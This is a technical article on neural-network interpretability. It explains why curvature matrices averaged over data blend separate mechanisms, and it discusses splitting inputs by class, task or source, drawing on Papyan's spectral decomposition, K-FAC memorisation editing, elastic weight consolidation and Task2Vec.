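# Computing curvature separately for clusters of inputs, and the circularity of choosing the clusters

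## Why curvature averaged over data can hide separate mechanisms

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a body of data. The curvature of a trained network measures how sharply its error or output changes when the weights move slightly from their trained values. Moving the weights in some directions badly damages the network's performance, while moving them in others has almost no effect. This difference matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, because those computations depend only on the weight changes that affect the outputs.

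In practice, curvature is averaged over many inputs, and different inputs may rely on different parts of the network. An average over French prose, chess commentary and long division mixes together the weights used for each. One remedy is to sort the inputs into clusters and compute the curvature of each cluster separately, hoping that each result exposes one piece of the computation. But this is circular, because good clusters group inputs that share a piece of the computation, and those pieces are what the researcher is trying to find.

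### From the loss to K-FAC

Write $\theta$ for the vector of all $D$ weights. A classifier, or a language model predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), turns an input $x$ into a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for every possible answer $y$. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, and the loss on $N$ examples is the average:

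$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\theta),\qquad \ell_n(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n).$$

The per-example gradient $g_n=\nabla_\theta\,\ell_n(\theta)$ lists $D$ slopes, one per weight, for the loss on example $n$ alone. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) build the usual curvature matrices from per-example quantities like this one in their tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*.

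The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$H=\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_n\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_n(\theta).$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top H v$ is the curvature of the loss along $v$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions that the matrix scales without rotating, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply upward, zero means it has no curvature, and a negative eigenvalue means it curves downward. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) note in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that nobody can compute or store all $D\times D$ entries of the matrix for a modern network. For a network with seven billion weights, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

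The Gauss-Newton matrix is the better-behaved part of the Hessian. Let $f_n$ be the network's raw outputs on example $n$, before they become probabilities, and $J_n$ the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights. The chain rule splits each example's Hessian in two:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_n=J_n^\top C_n J_n+\sum_m r_{nm}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_{nm}.$$

Here $C_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual $r_{nm}$ is the first derivative with respect to output $m$, which for a classifier is the predicted probability of answer $m$ minus one if $m$ is right and minus zero if it is wrong. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second:

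$$G=\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top C_n J_n.$$

The loss is convex in the outputs, so $G$ is positive semidefinite, meaning $v^\top Gv$ is never negative. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between $G$ and $H$ by the size of the residuals, so the two are equal when the network fits its data perfectly.

The Fisher information matrix, or Fisher for short, starts from probabilities instead of errors:

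$$F=\frac1N\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\!\left[s\,s^\top\right],\qquad s=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n).$$

The answers $y$ in this average come from the network's own predictions, so the Fisher can be computed without labels. It measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change. For a small step $\delta$ in the weights, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. For the loss above, $F$ and $G$ are the same matrix because $C_n$ depends on the predicted probabilities, not on the correct answer.

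The empirical Fisher replaces the network's own answers with the labels in the data:

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_n g_n g_n^\top.$$

Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ does not estimate $F$ in any statistical sense, because its labels are not sampled from the network's predictions. For a regression network with one output and squared loss, the Fisher averages $\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^\top$ (taking the noise variance as one), while the empirical Fisher averages $r_n^2\,\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^\top$, where $r_n$ is the residual on example $n$. An example that the network fits exactly therefore contributes nothing to $\tilde F$, however much machinery the network needs to fit it. Anyone who uses the empirical Fisher to look for mechanisms is looking mainly at the inputs that the network gets wrong.

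Even the Fisher is too large to write down, and the standard shortcut is K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which comes from Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering the layer and $b$ the gradient that arrives at its output side during backpropagation. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $ba^\top$, or $a\otimes b$ as a flat vector, so the layer's block of the Fisher is the average of a Kronecker product (every entry of one matrix multiplied by the whole of another). K-FAC replaces that average of products with a product of averages:

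$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\!\left[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\!\left[bb^\top\right]=A\otimes B.$$

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the exact block has about $2\times10^{15}$ entries, while the two factors together have about 137 million. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods that trace predictions back to training data, gives the usual reason for the substitution: a neural network's Hessian is intractable and may not be positive definite. Martens and Grosse call the factorisation a major approximation that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They say it nevertheless seems fairly accurate in practice, and illustrate this on the middle layers of a small digit classifier.

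### A mechanism as a direction in weight space

A mechanism here is any part of a network's computation that some inputs use and others do not, represented as a direction, or a low-dimensional subspace, of weight space. If $v$ is the direction of a mechanism for French verb endings, then moving the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\varepsilon v$ should change the predictions on French sentences but not on long division. An input counts as using the mechanism when the curvature along $v$, computed on that input alone, is above zero.

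*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) adopts this picture under the name of subnetworks, which are directions in parameter space that matter to the predictions of only some of the data. Its method, L3D, looks for these directions in per-example gradients. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, because they obscure the ones that do. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. To find them, the paper replaces the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. The original weights minimise this loss because every residual there is zero, and for the same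 reason the Hessian at that point reduces to an average of outer products of output gradients.

Curvature describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the trained weights. If a mechanism needs a long or winding path through weight space, the first step of that path may look quite different from the mechanism itself. The idea that networks split into separate mechanisms at all is also a hypothesis, as Chrisman and colleagues say of their own version.

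### The two averaging identities

Write $F_x=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[ss^\top]$ for the Fisher of a single input. The definition of $F$ then reads

$$F=\frac1N\sum_x F_x,$$

so the Fisher of a dataset is the mean of its per-example Fishers. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, start from the same formula, and find that the choice of inputs in the average strongly affects what its leading eigenvectors separate.

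Now take any partition, an assignment of every input to exactly one of $K$ clusters. Let cluster $k$ hold $N_k$ inputs, a share $p_k=N_k/N$ of the data, and let $F_k$ be the mean of $F_x$ over that cluster only. Grouping the terms of the sum by cluster gives

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{k}\sum_{x\in k}F_x=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x\in k}F_x=\sum_k p_kF_k.$$

The pooled curvature is the average of the cluster curvatures, weighted by each cluster's share of the data. This identity holds for any partition, so a split by the length of the file name satisfies it as well as a split by subject matter. The Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher also satisfy both identities, since each is a mean over examples.

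### Two mechanisms, two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show what pooling does. Let mechanism 1 lie along the first axis, at 0 degrees, and let 90% of inputs use it and nothing else. Mechanism 2 lies at 60 degrees, and the other 10% of inputs use only that. Suppose that each input has unit curvature along its own mechanism and none at right angles to it, as happens when the network has a single yes-or-no output. With $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0.5,\,0.866)$, the pooled matrix is

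$$F=0.9\,u_1u_1^\top+0.1\,u_2u_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.925&0.043\\0.043&0.075\end{pmatrix}.$$

The averaged curvature matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.927 and 0.073, with eigenvectors at about 3 and 93 degrees. The first eigenvector nearly matches the direction of the common mechanism, but the eigenvector closest to the rare mechanism is off by about 33 degrees. This error cannot be detected from the eigenvalues.

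Splitting the data correctly fixes this. The average curvature is $u_1u_1^\top$ over cluster 1 and $u_2u_2^\top$ over cluster 2. Each matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and the corresponding eigenvectors lie at exactly 0 and 60 degrees.

The geometry contributes to the problem along with the 90/10 imbalance. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, so no pooled curvature matrix can return a pair of directions 60 degrees apart. With a 50/50 mixture, the eigenvectors would lie at 30 and 120 degrees, and the pooled matrix would miss both mechanisms. If the mechanisms were perpendicular, the pooled matrix would recover both even from the 90/10 mixture, without any clustering. Chrisman and colleagues think it highly unlikely that real circuits occupy perpendicular directions, because a network restricted to such directions could fit far fewer circuits into the same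 weights.

Inputs that use mechanism 2 have 70% of their full curvature along the 93-degree eigenvector, and inputs that use mechanism 1 have about 0.3%. The eigenvector is therefore close to the best direction for damaging the rare behaviour while sparing the common one, even though it represents the mechanism poorly. So a successful edit along a pooled eigenvector is weak evidence that the eigenvector is a mechanism.

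K-FAC makes the blending worse, because the second identity fails for it. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two factors computed on cluster $k$, the pooled K-FAC matrix is

$$\Big(\sum_j p_jA_j\Big)\otimes\Big(\sum_k p_kB_k\Big)=\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\,A_j\otimes B_k,$$

and this sum contains terms that pair the activations of one cluster with the output gradients of another. Consider two mechanisms in a single layer, again with shares of 90% and 10%, and make life easy by letting their activations be perpendicular unit vectors, and their output gradients likewise. The exact Fisher then has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, one for each mechanism. K-FAC returns four: 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Both of the 0.09s belong to hybrids that no input uses, and the rare mechanism has sunk beneath them, from 0.1 to 0.01. Real activations are never this tidy, so the numbers are a caricature, but they suggest that a K-FAC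 spectrum can push rare mechanisms down much faster than their rarity alone would.

### What a pooled spectrum separates in a language model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, is the fullest study of pooled curvature in a language model. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, whose public training data let them find passages the model had memorized. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and collected the K-FAC factors for its MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that alternate with attention. They took the labels for computing the gradients from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher requires.

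Their first test compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate different parts of the spectrum. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the bottom half of the eigenvectors were 23.1% higher on memorised text than on ordinary text, and activations along the top tenth were 26% higher on ordinary text. So they tried removing the bottom part of the spectrum.

The edit works on one weight matrix at a time. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the output-gradient factor $B$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of the activation factor $A$. The matrix $W$ is a sum of components $u_iv_j^\top$ with coefficients $u_i^\top Wv_j$, and K-FAC assigns each component the curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the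 three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

They measured recitation by giving the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They used a second set of famous quotations, which played no part in tuning any of the edits, to test whether the effect carried over. One rival method, Balanced Subnet, uses a list of passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other, truncation by singular value decomposition (SVD), drops the smallest components of a weight matrix and uses no curvature.

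| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and all three edits raise it. The K-FAC edit does clearly better than Balanced Subnet on the quotations, but its results are close to those of plain SVD truncation, which weakens any claim that curvature in particular made the difference. Other results in the study support curvature more strongly. On the 1-billion-parameter model, exact recitation of quotations fell to 27.7% with K-FAC and to 39.6% with SVD. In an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for a tenth of its training pictures, both edits cut recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to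 3.5%. K-FAC recovered the true label for 66.5% of those pictures, compared with 58.9% for SVD.

The edit's effects on other skills are more direct evidence about mechanisms. The edited language model kept 95–106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. On one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model.

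The bottom of this spectrum therefore mixes memorised passages, arithmetic and the names of chief executives. These are unlikely to share a mechanism, but plausibly few inputs need any one of them. A pooled eigenvalue multiplies how sharp a direction is for the inputs that depend on it by the fraction of inputs that do. An eigenvalue of 0.01 can mean that every input depends on the direction weakly or that one input in a hundred depends on it strongly. Merullo and colleagues allow that the low-curvature directions behind arithmetic might be precise and sophisticated structure rather than rote memory, and say that any full explanation of why some tasks are more fragile is speculation for now. They also used known memorised passages to help choose which layers to edit, so the procedure was not entirely free of labels.

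### Dilution, not cancellation

In these results, flat directions carry the memorised text, even though earlier work had found that memorised examples sit at unusually sharp points of the loss. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The loss curves sharply along a different direction for each memorised passage, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over the data. Directions that serve many inputs recur across examples, so their curvature adds up and stands out in the average.

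That account seems right except for one word. The private directions, they write, "largely cancel in the average", and for the matrix they computed this cannot happen. The curvature of a single input's Fisher along a direction $v$ is

$$v^\top F_xv=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[(s^\top v)^2\right]\ge 0,$$

an average of squares. No other input can contribute a negative amount to offset it. K-FAC offers no way round this, because both of its factors are averages of outer products and the Kronecker product of two positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite. The rare directions undergo dilution: an input that alone uses a direction contributes its curvature divided by the size of the dataset, which is the factor of roughly $1/|D|$ that Bernstein and colleagues give for memorised samples (their $D$ is the dataset). In an average over 20 million token positions,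 a direction that matters at one position would have to be 20 million times as sharp there to match a direction that matters equally at all of them.

At a minimum of the loss, the per-example gradients sum to zero, although few of them are zero individually. The diagonal entries of the Fisher average squared gradients, so they can't cancel. The off-diagonal entries can, and they carry information about orientation. For example, two inputs with unit curvature along directions at plus and minus 45 degrees average to a matrix with one half in each diagonal entry and zero elsewhere. The total curvature is preserved, but every direction is now an eigenvector, so the two original directions can't be recovered from the average.

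Curvatures from different examples can cancel in the full Hessian because it includes the residual term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops. For example, a network with one weight $\theta$, output $f=\tfrac12\theta^2$, and squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ has $f'=0$ at $\theta=0$, so its Gauss-Newton matrix there is zero for every input. The Hessian on an example with target $y$ is $(f-y)\cdot1=-y$. Two examples with targets 1 and −1 therefore have curvatures of −1 and +1, which average to zero. This cancellation requires nonzero residuals, so it fades as the network fits its data.

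The distinction matters for what a flat pooled direction can tell anyone. Every cluster's curvature is at least zero, so the second identity yields

$$v^\top Fv\;\ge\;p_k\,v^\top F_kv\qquad\text{for every cluster }k.$$

If the pooled Fisher is exactly flat along $v$, then the Fisher for every cluster and every input is also flat along $v$. If the pooled curvature is low but not zero, the curvature within cluster $k$ can be up to $1/p_k$ times as large. With the pooled Hessian, individual clusters can be curved even along a direction that is exactly flat in the average.

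### Conditioning on clusters

If a mechanism is faint because 90% of the inputs do not use it, we can leave those inputs out. Computing $F_k$ on the inputs of one cluster raises the curvature they contribute by a factor of $1/p_k$, which is tenfold for the rare mechanism in the two-weight example. It also removes the other inputs' contributions, which corrects the angle. Rescaling the pooled matrix would raise the curvature but leave the angle unchanged.

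The procedure can reveal something only if some of the weights that matter for the whole dataset don't matter for a cluster. Chrisman and colleagues start from this premise. They state that large networks have many flat directions with respect to all of their training data, and that a subset likely has additional ones specific to it. By the inequality above, a direction that is flat for the whole dataset is flat for every part of it, so a subset can never have fewer flat directions than the whole. Whether it has more is an empirical question. In the two-weight example, the pooled matrix has no flat direction, while cluster 1 is flat at 90 degrees and cluster 2 at 150 degrees. A large random half of the same data would contain both kinds of input in about the same proportions as the whole, so its curvature matrix would have the same two eigenvectors, at about 3 and 93 degrees, and no flat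 direction.

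## Splitting the data by class label

Using a random half of the data fails because the choice is unrelated to how the network treats its inputs. The class labels in a classifier's training data give a split that plausibly is related. We can put all the cats in one cluster and all the trucks in another, and compute the Fisher $F_c$ on the inputs of class $c$ alone. With $C$ classes of equal size, the pooled Fisher is the average of the $C$ class matrices. This split requires no knowledge of the mechanisms.

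The Hessian's eigenvalues also gave a reason to expect labels to matter. In 2016 and 2017 Levent Sagun and colleagues plotted them for networks with a few thousand weights. They saw a continuous heap of eigenvalues near zero, called the bulk, and a few outliers far above it, about as many as there were classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) found the same pattern in full-sized image classifiers and traced the outliers to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian.

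### Papyan's decomposition

In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), Vardan Papyan, a statistician then at Stanford, explained the outliers. He extended the explanation to the rest of the spectrum in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), and the account below follows that later paper.

Each gradient gets three indices. Let $g_{icc'}$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of true class $c$, computed as if its label were the candidate class $c'$. A photograph of a cat then has one gradient for "cat", one for "dog", one for "truck" and so on, and only the first of these appears in ordinary training. If $p_{icc'}$ is the probability that the network gives to the candidate, and each class has $n$ examples, the Fisher from the previous section becomes

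$$F=\sum_{i,c,c'}w_{icc'}\,g_{icc'}g_{icc'}^\top,\qquad w_{icc'}=\frac{p_{icc'}}{nC}.$$

The next step uses one fact twice: the average outer product of a set of vectors equals the outer product of their mean plus their covariance around it. First hold $c$ and $c'$ fixed and average over examples, which gives a mean gradient $g_{cc'}$ with total weight $w_{cc'}$ ("cats, scored as dogs"). Then hold only $c$ fixed and average over the wrong candidates, which gives a class mean $g_c$ with total weight $w_c$. The result is

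$$F=\sum_c w_c\,g_cg_c^\top+\sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}w_{cc'}\,d_{cc'}d_{cc'}^\top+\sum_{i,c,c'}w_{icc'}\,e_{icc'}e_{icc'}^\top+\sum_c w_{cc}\,g_{cc}g_{cc}^\top,$$

where $d_{cc'}=g_{cc'}-g_c$ and $e_{icc'}=g_{icc'}-g_{cc'}$. This is exact algebra and holds for any classifier, trained or not. The empirical content lies in how large each term is and which part of the spectrum it produces.

| Term | What it measures | Largest rank with 10 classes | Feature of the spectrum |
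|---|---|---|---|
| Class | mean gradient of each true class | 10 | the outliers |
| Cross-class | spread among the wrong candidates for one class | 80 | a smaller bump, or "mini-bulk" |
| Within-class | spread among examples of one class | set by the number of examples | the main bulk |
| True-label | mean gradient for the correct answer | 10 | none visible |

Papyan explains the last row by the fact that training drives the average gradient towards zero. A more precise explanation is that, for any single input, the gradients for all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. Therefore $w_cg_c=-w_{cc}g_{cc}$, so the true-label term points along the same direction as the class term and is smaller by the factor $w_c/w_{cc}$. This factor is about 1% for a network that assigns the right answer 99% probability on average. The identity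 also implies that moving the weights along the class direction $g_c$ trades probability between the right answer and all the wrong ones on inputs of class $c$.

### The measurements

To match terms to features, Papyan used "knockouts", in which he subtracted one term from the matrix (or projected out its directions), recomputed the spectrum, and checked which feature had disappeared. He tested this on VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights, using 136 training images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Removing the class term removed the ten outliers, removing the cross-class term removed the mini-bulk, and removing the within-class term removed the main bulk. In this network the mini-bulk lay below the main bulk, whereas Papyan's schematic drawing places it between the main bulk and the outliers. It was visible only on a logarithmic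 scale, and a researcher looking only for outlying eigenvalues would have missed it.

The evidence for the outliers is broader. For the 2019 paper, Papyan trained three architectures on three image datasets, using 20 sample sizes from 10 to 5,000 images per class and 100 learning rates for each, for a total of 18,000 training runs. He kept the best learning rate for each combination. The largest $C$ eigenvalues of the full matrix were close to those of the class term. The class term's eigenvalues can be computed from a $C\times C$ table of inner products between class means, so a few averages over labelled groups approximate the top of the spectrum without searching for eigenvectors.

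The 2020 paper also tests class matrices directly. K-FAC, as the previous section showed, pairs the activations of one cluster with the output gradients of another. Papyan computed the two factors separately for each class and averaged their products,

$$F_W\approx\frac1C\sum_cA_c\otimes B_c,$$

and named this class-distinct factorised approximate curvature, or CFAC. On an eight-layer fully connected network, CFAC matched the true spectrum much better than K-FAC did in the deeper layers, on all three datasets. In the shallower layers the gain depended on the dataset, and in the second layer on CIFAR-10 CFAC was as far off as K-FAC.

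A label split does establish that part of a pooled spectrum is group structure. The top eigenvalues of these classifiers arise from averaging over groups of inputs whose mean gradients differ, and the labels identify those groups. The size of a group matters too. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derive the eigenvalues exactly for linear networks of any depth and find that, with squared loss, the sharpness of the solution is directly related to the share of the data in the largest class.

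However, a single outlier does not belong to a single class. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which has about 24 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and found eight clear outliers, ranging from 20 to 829, above a bulk with a median of 0.013. They moved the weights slightly along each outlier eigenvector and recorded the accuracy on every class. Along the leading eigenvector, accuracy rose on cats, frogs and dogs and fell on planes and horses. Along another, accuracy on cats and accuracy on dogs moved in opposite directions. This is to be expected from the two-weight example, because class means need not be perpendicular. The eigenvectors are also rough estimates, since the subspace computed from 128 images was on average 24 degrees away from the one computed from 512.

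### Outliers from random numbers

A simple random model of gradients suggests that a class direction may not reveal anything about how the network recognises the class. A logit is one of the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, and its gradient measures how much each weight affects it on a given input. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent Properties of the Local Geometry of Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured the cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) between logit gradients for pairs of inputs. Gradients of the same logit were similar whatever the classes of the two inputs, and slightly more similar when both inputs belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. These patterns held for fully connected and convolutional networks, both before and after training.

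They then replaced the network with a random model. In this model, the gradient of logit $k$ on an input is a fixed random vector $c_k$ plus fresh random noise, and the logits themselves are random numbers. With 1,000 weights, 10 classes and 300 examples, they set the noise so that two gradients of the same logit had a cosine similarity of 0.67, as in the real networks. The model's Hessian has a bulk and nine outliers, or ten if the vectors $c_k$ differ in length. About 71% of the power of the loss gradient lies in the span of the top ten eigenvectors. The model has no images or features, and the outliers appear because each logit has its own typical gradient direction.

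Early in Papyan's training runs on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, the means $g_{cc'}$ grouped by candidate class. They regrouped by true class only around epoch 10 in one network and epoch 18 in another, both out of 350. The model helps explain the early grouping, because an untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so the gradient for "dog" is nearly the same on any input. The model does not explain the separate cross-class bump or the bulk in Papyan's spectra. If every input had exactly the same gradient for a given logit, the whole Gauss-Newton matrix would have rank at most $C-1$, and neither would appear. Their presence is evidence that gradients depend on the input as well as on the output.

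Splitting by class can produce distinct directions even for a network's final biases, which are constants added to the logits whatever the input. Take three equally common classes, and suppose that the network always gives 90% to the true class and 5% to each of the others. The pooled Fisher of the three biases has eigenvalues 0.0925, 0.0925 and 0, so no direction stands out in the plane of the first two eigenvectors. After a split by class, each matrix has a clear leading eigenvector, "this class up, the other two down", with eigenvalue 0.135 against 0.05 for the next. The three leading eigenvectors lie 60 degrees apart. They reflect the geometry of the labels rather than directions that only some inputs use, since inputs of the other two classes have a curvature of 0.071 along each one, more than half that of the class it came from. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026)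 similarly separates the true class from its competitors using only the algebra of the loss.

Several other results support this. Papyan proves that the outliers, mini-bulk and bulk all appear in multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, on simple synthetic data. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) shows that, for data drawn from several Gaussian clouds with perpendicular means, the class means can be the outlier eigenvectors of a Hessian taken with all weights at zero, before any learning has happened. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the number of classes is a major cause of another regularity, the concentration of the Hessian in blocks along its diagonal.

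Outliers can also appear without classes. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) trained a small network on a regression task with random inputs and no categories. Its Hessian still had separated outliers, and their number grew with the dimension of the input. Arjevani attributes them to symmetry. Near the trained network there is a more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has large sets of exactly equal eigenvalues, and moving from there back to the trained network splits these sets apart. For $k$ classes, one set of $k-1$ equal eigenvalues becomes $k-1$ outliers. Papyan's decomposition still holds, because it is an identity, but the presence of outliers is poor evidence for whatever grouping a researcher has in mind.

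### One class, several mechanisms

Even if a class direction deep inside the network doesn't just reflect the output geometry, it might not be one mechanism, because a network can reach the same label in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, point out that backgrounds correlate with object categories in most image datasets, so a network can identify an object by its shape or by its background. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both are invariant to the same set of changes in how the data are generated, such as a new background behind the same object.

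To get networks that fail this test, they added artificial cues to standard datasets. In one, they placed a small square on each CIFAR-10 image at a position that indicated its label. In another, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose category corresponded to the image's label. They trained one ResNet-18 on images with the square and one on images without it, using the same ten labels for both. When they moved the squares to random positions, the first network did much worse but the second did not.

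Their comparison is between networks, but nothing prevents one network from using both methods. Say that it recognises 90% of ships by the water and the other 10%, in dry dock, by the hull. The averaging identity applies inside a class just as it does to the whole dataset, so

$$F_{\text{ship}}=0.9\,F_{\text{water}}+0.1\,F_{\text{hull}}.$$

As in the two-weight example, this matrix may have no eigenvector along the hull mechanism. In Papyan's decomposition, the difference between the two groups' mean gradients is part of the within-class term, with a weight of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ relative to the class's total if the network is equally confident about both groups. An analysis by label treats that term, which is the main bulk, as scatter.

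A single computation can also serve several classes. A fur detector would serve cats, dogs, deer and horses, so its direction would appear in four of the ten class matrices, mixed with something different in each and with nothing to identify it as the same direction. Computations near the input, such as edge detection, serve every class and would appear in all ten. Papyan's measurements are consistent with this. The class means of the activations separate from the bulk only gradually with depth, and the class information in the output gradients fades as they are backpropagated towards the first layer. This is probably why CFAC helps most in deep layers. Splitting by label works best close to the output, but that is also where it is most likely to find only the label geometry.

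Labels become a problem outside image classification. The obvious label for a language model is the next token, but there are tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions in a typical layer. Papyan notes that when classes outnumber the dimensions of the features, the spectrum has no outliers, although one can still compute the class means. The token "the" can also follow almost any kind of text, so a cluster of inputs with that label would mix chess commentary with French grammar lessons. Coarser labels, such as the task or the source of a text, avoid at least this mixing.

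## Splitting the data by task or source

Datasets often come already sorted by task or source. For example, a text corpus may separate code from encyclopedia articles, and a mathematics benchmark may separate addition from subtraction. We can treat each group, which is usually large, as a cluster and compute its curvature matrix $F_k$ separately. However, people chose these groups, and a network's computation may not divide along the same lines.

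### Elastic weight consolidation and Task2Vec

One early use of a separate Fisher for each task was to stop networks from forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B usually gets much worse at A, because the second round of training overwrites weights that A needed. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, countered this with elastic weight consolidation. After training on A, they computed the diagonal of the Fisher on A's data, which gives one number $F_i$ per weight. They then trained on B, adding to its loss a penalty for moving the weights that A depends on:

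$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-a_i)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty discourages moving each weight away from $a_i$, most strongly for the weights that A's predictions are most sensitive to.

They also measured whether two tasks in one network rely on the same weights. If $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_2$ are the two tasks' Fishers, each divided by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), the overlap is

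$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(\hat F_1\hat F_2)^{1/2}\right].$$

The overlap equals 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when the tasks have no sensitive directions in common. The tasks were all digit recognition, but each used a different fixed shuffle of the pixels. When the shuffle affected only an 8×8 square in the middle of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When it affected a 26×26 square, nearly the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output. That makes sense, because the two tasks need to process the pixels differently but can use the same later layers to identify the digit.

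The diagonal alone can give a misleading overlap. Suppose a network has two weights, and one task's mechanism lies at 45 degrees and another's at −45 degrees. The directions are perpendicular, so the overlap of the full matrices is 0. But both diagonals are (0.5, 0.5), so their overlap is 1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. They trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and added noise only to the part of weight space that was irrelevant according to the Fisher. In theory, this noise should have had no effect, but it lowered the score as much as noise scaled by the inverse of the Fisher. A zero in a task's diagonal Fisher is therefore weak evidence that the task does not use that weight.

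In *Task2Vec*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) used the Fisher to describe the task itself. They took a ResNet-34 image network already trained on ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer for each new task. They then computed the diagonal Fisher of all the other weights and averaged it within each filter, a small group of weights that the network slides across the image. This gave a list of numbers for each task, one per filter. To compare tasks $a$ and $b$, with lists $F_a$ and $F_b$, they took the cosine distance between $F_a/(F_a+F_b)$ and $F_b/(F_a+F_b)$, dividing entry by entry so that filters with large values did not dominate.

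Task2Vec computed the Fisher separately for 1,460 tasks and measured the distances between them. For tasks of telling species apart, the distances agreed well with biological taxonomy. The clothing tasks are better evidence, because they all used the same kind of photographs and differed only in what the network had to recognise. A description that used just the network's average activations grouped all of these tasks together. The Fisher placed the task of recognising jeans close to the tasks of recognising denim and ripped clothes. So a task's curvature reflects what the network has to work out as well as what the inputs look like.

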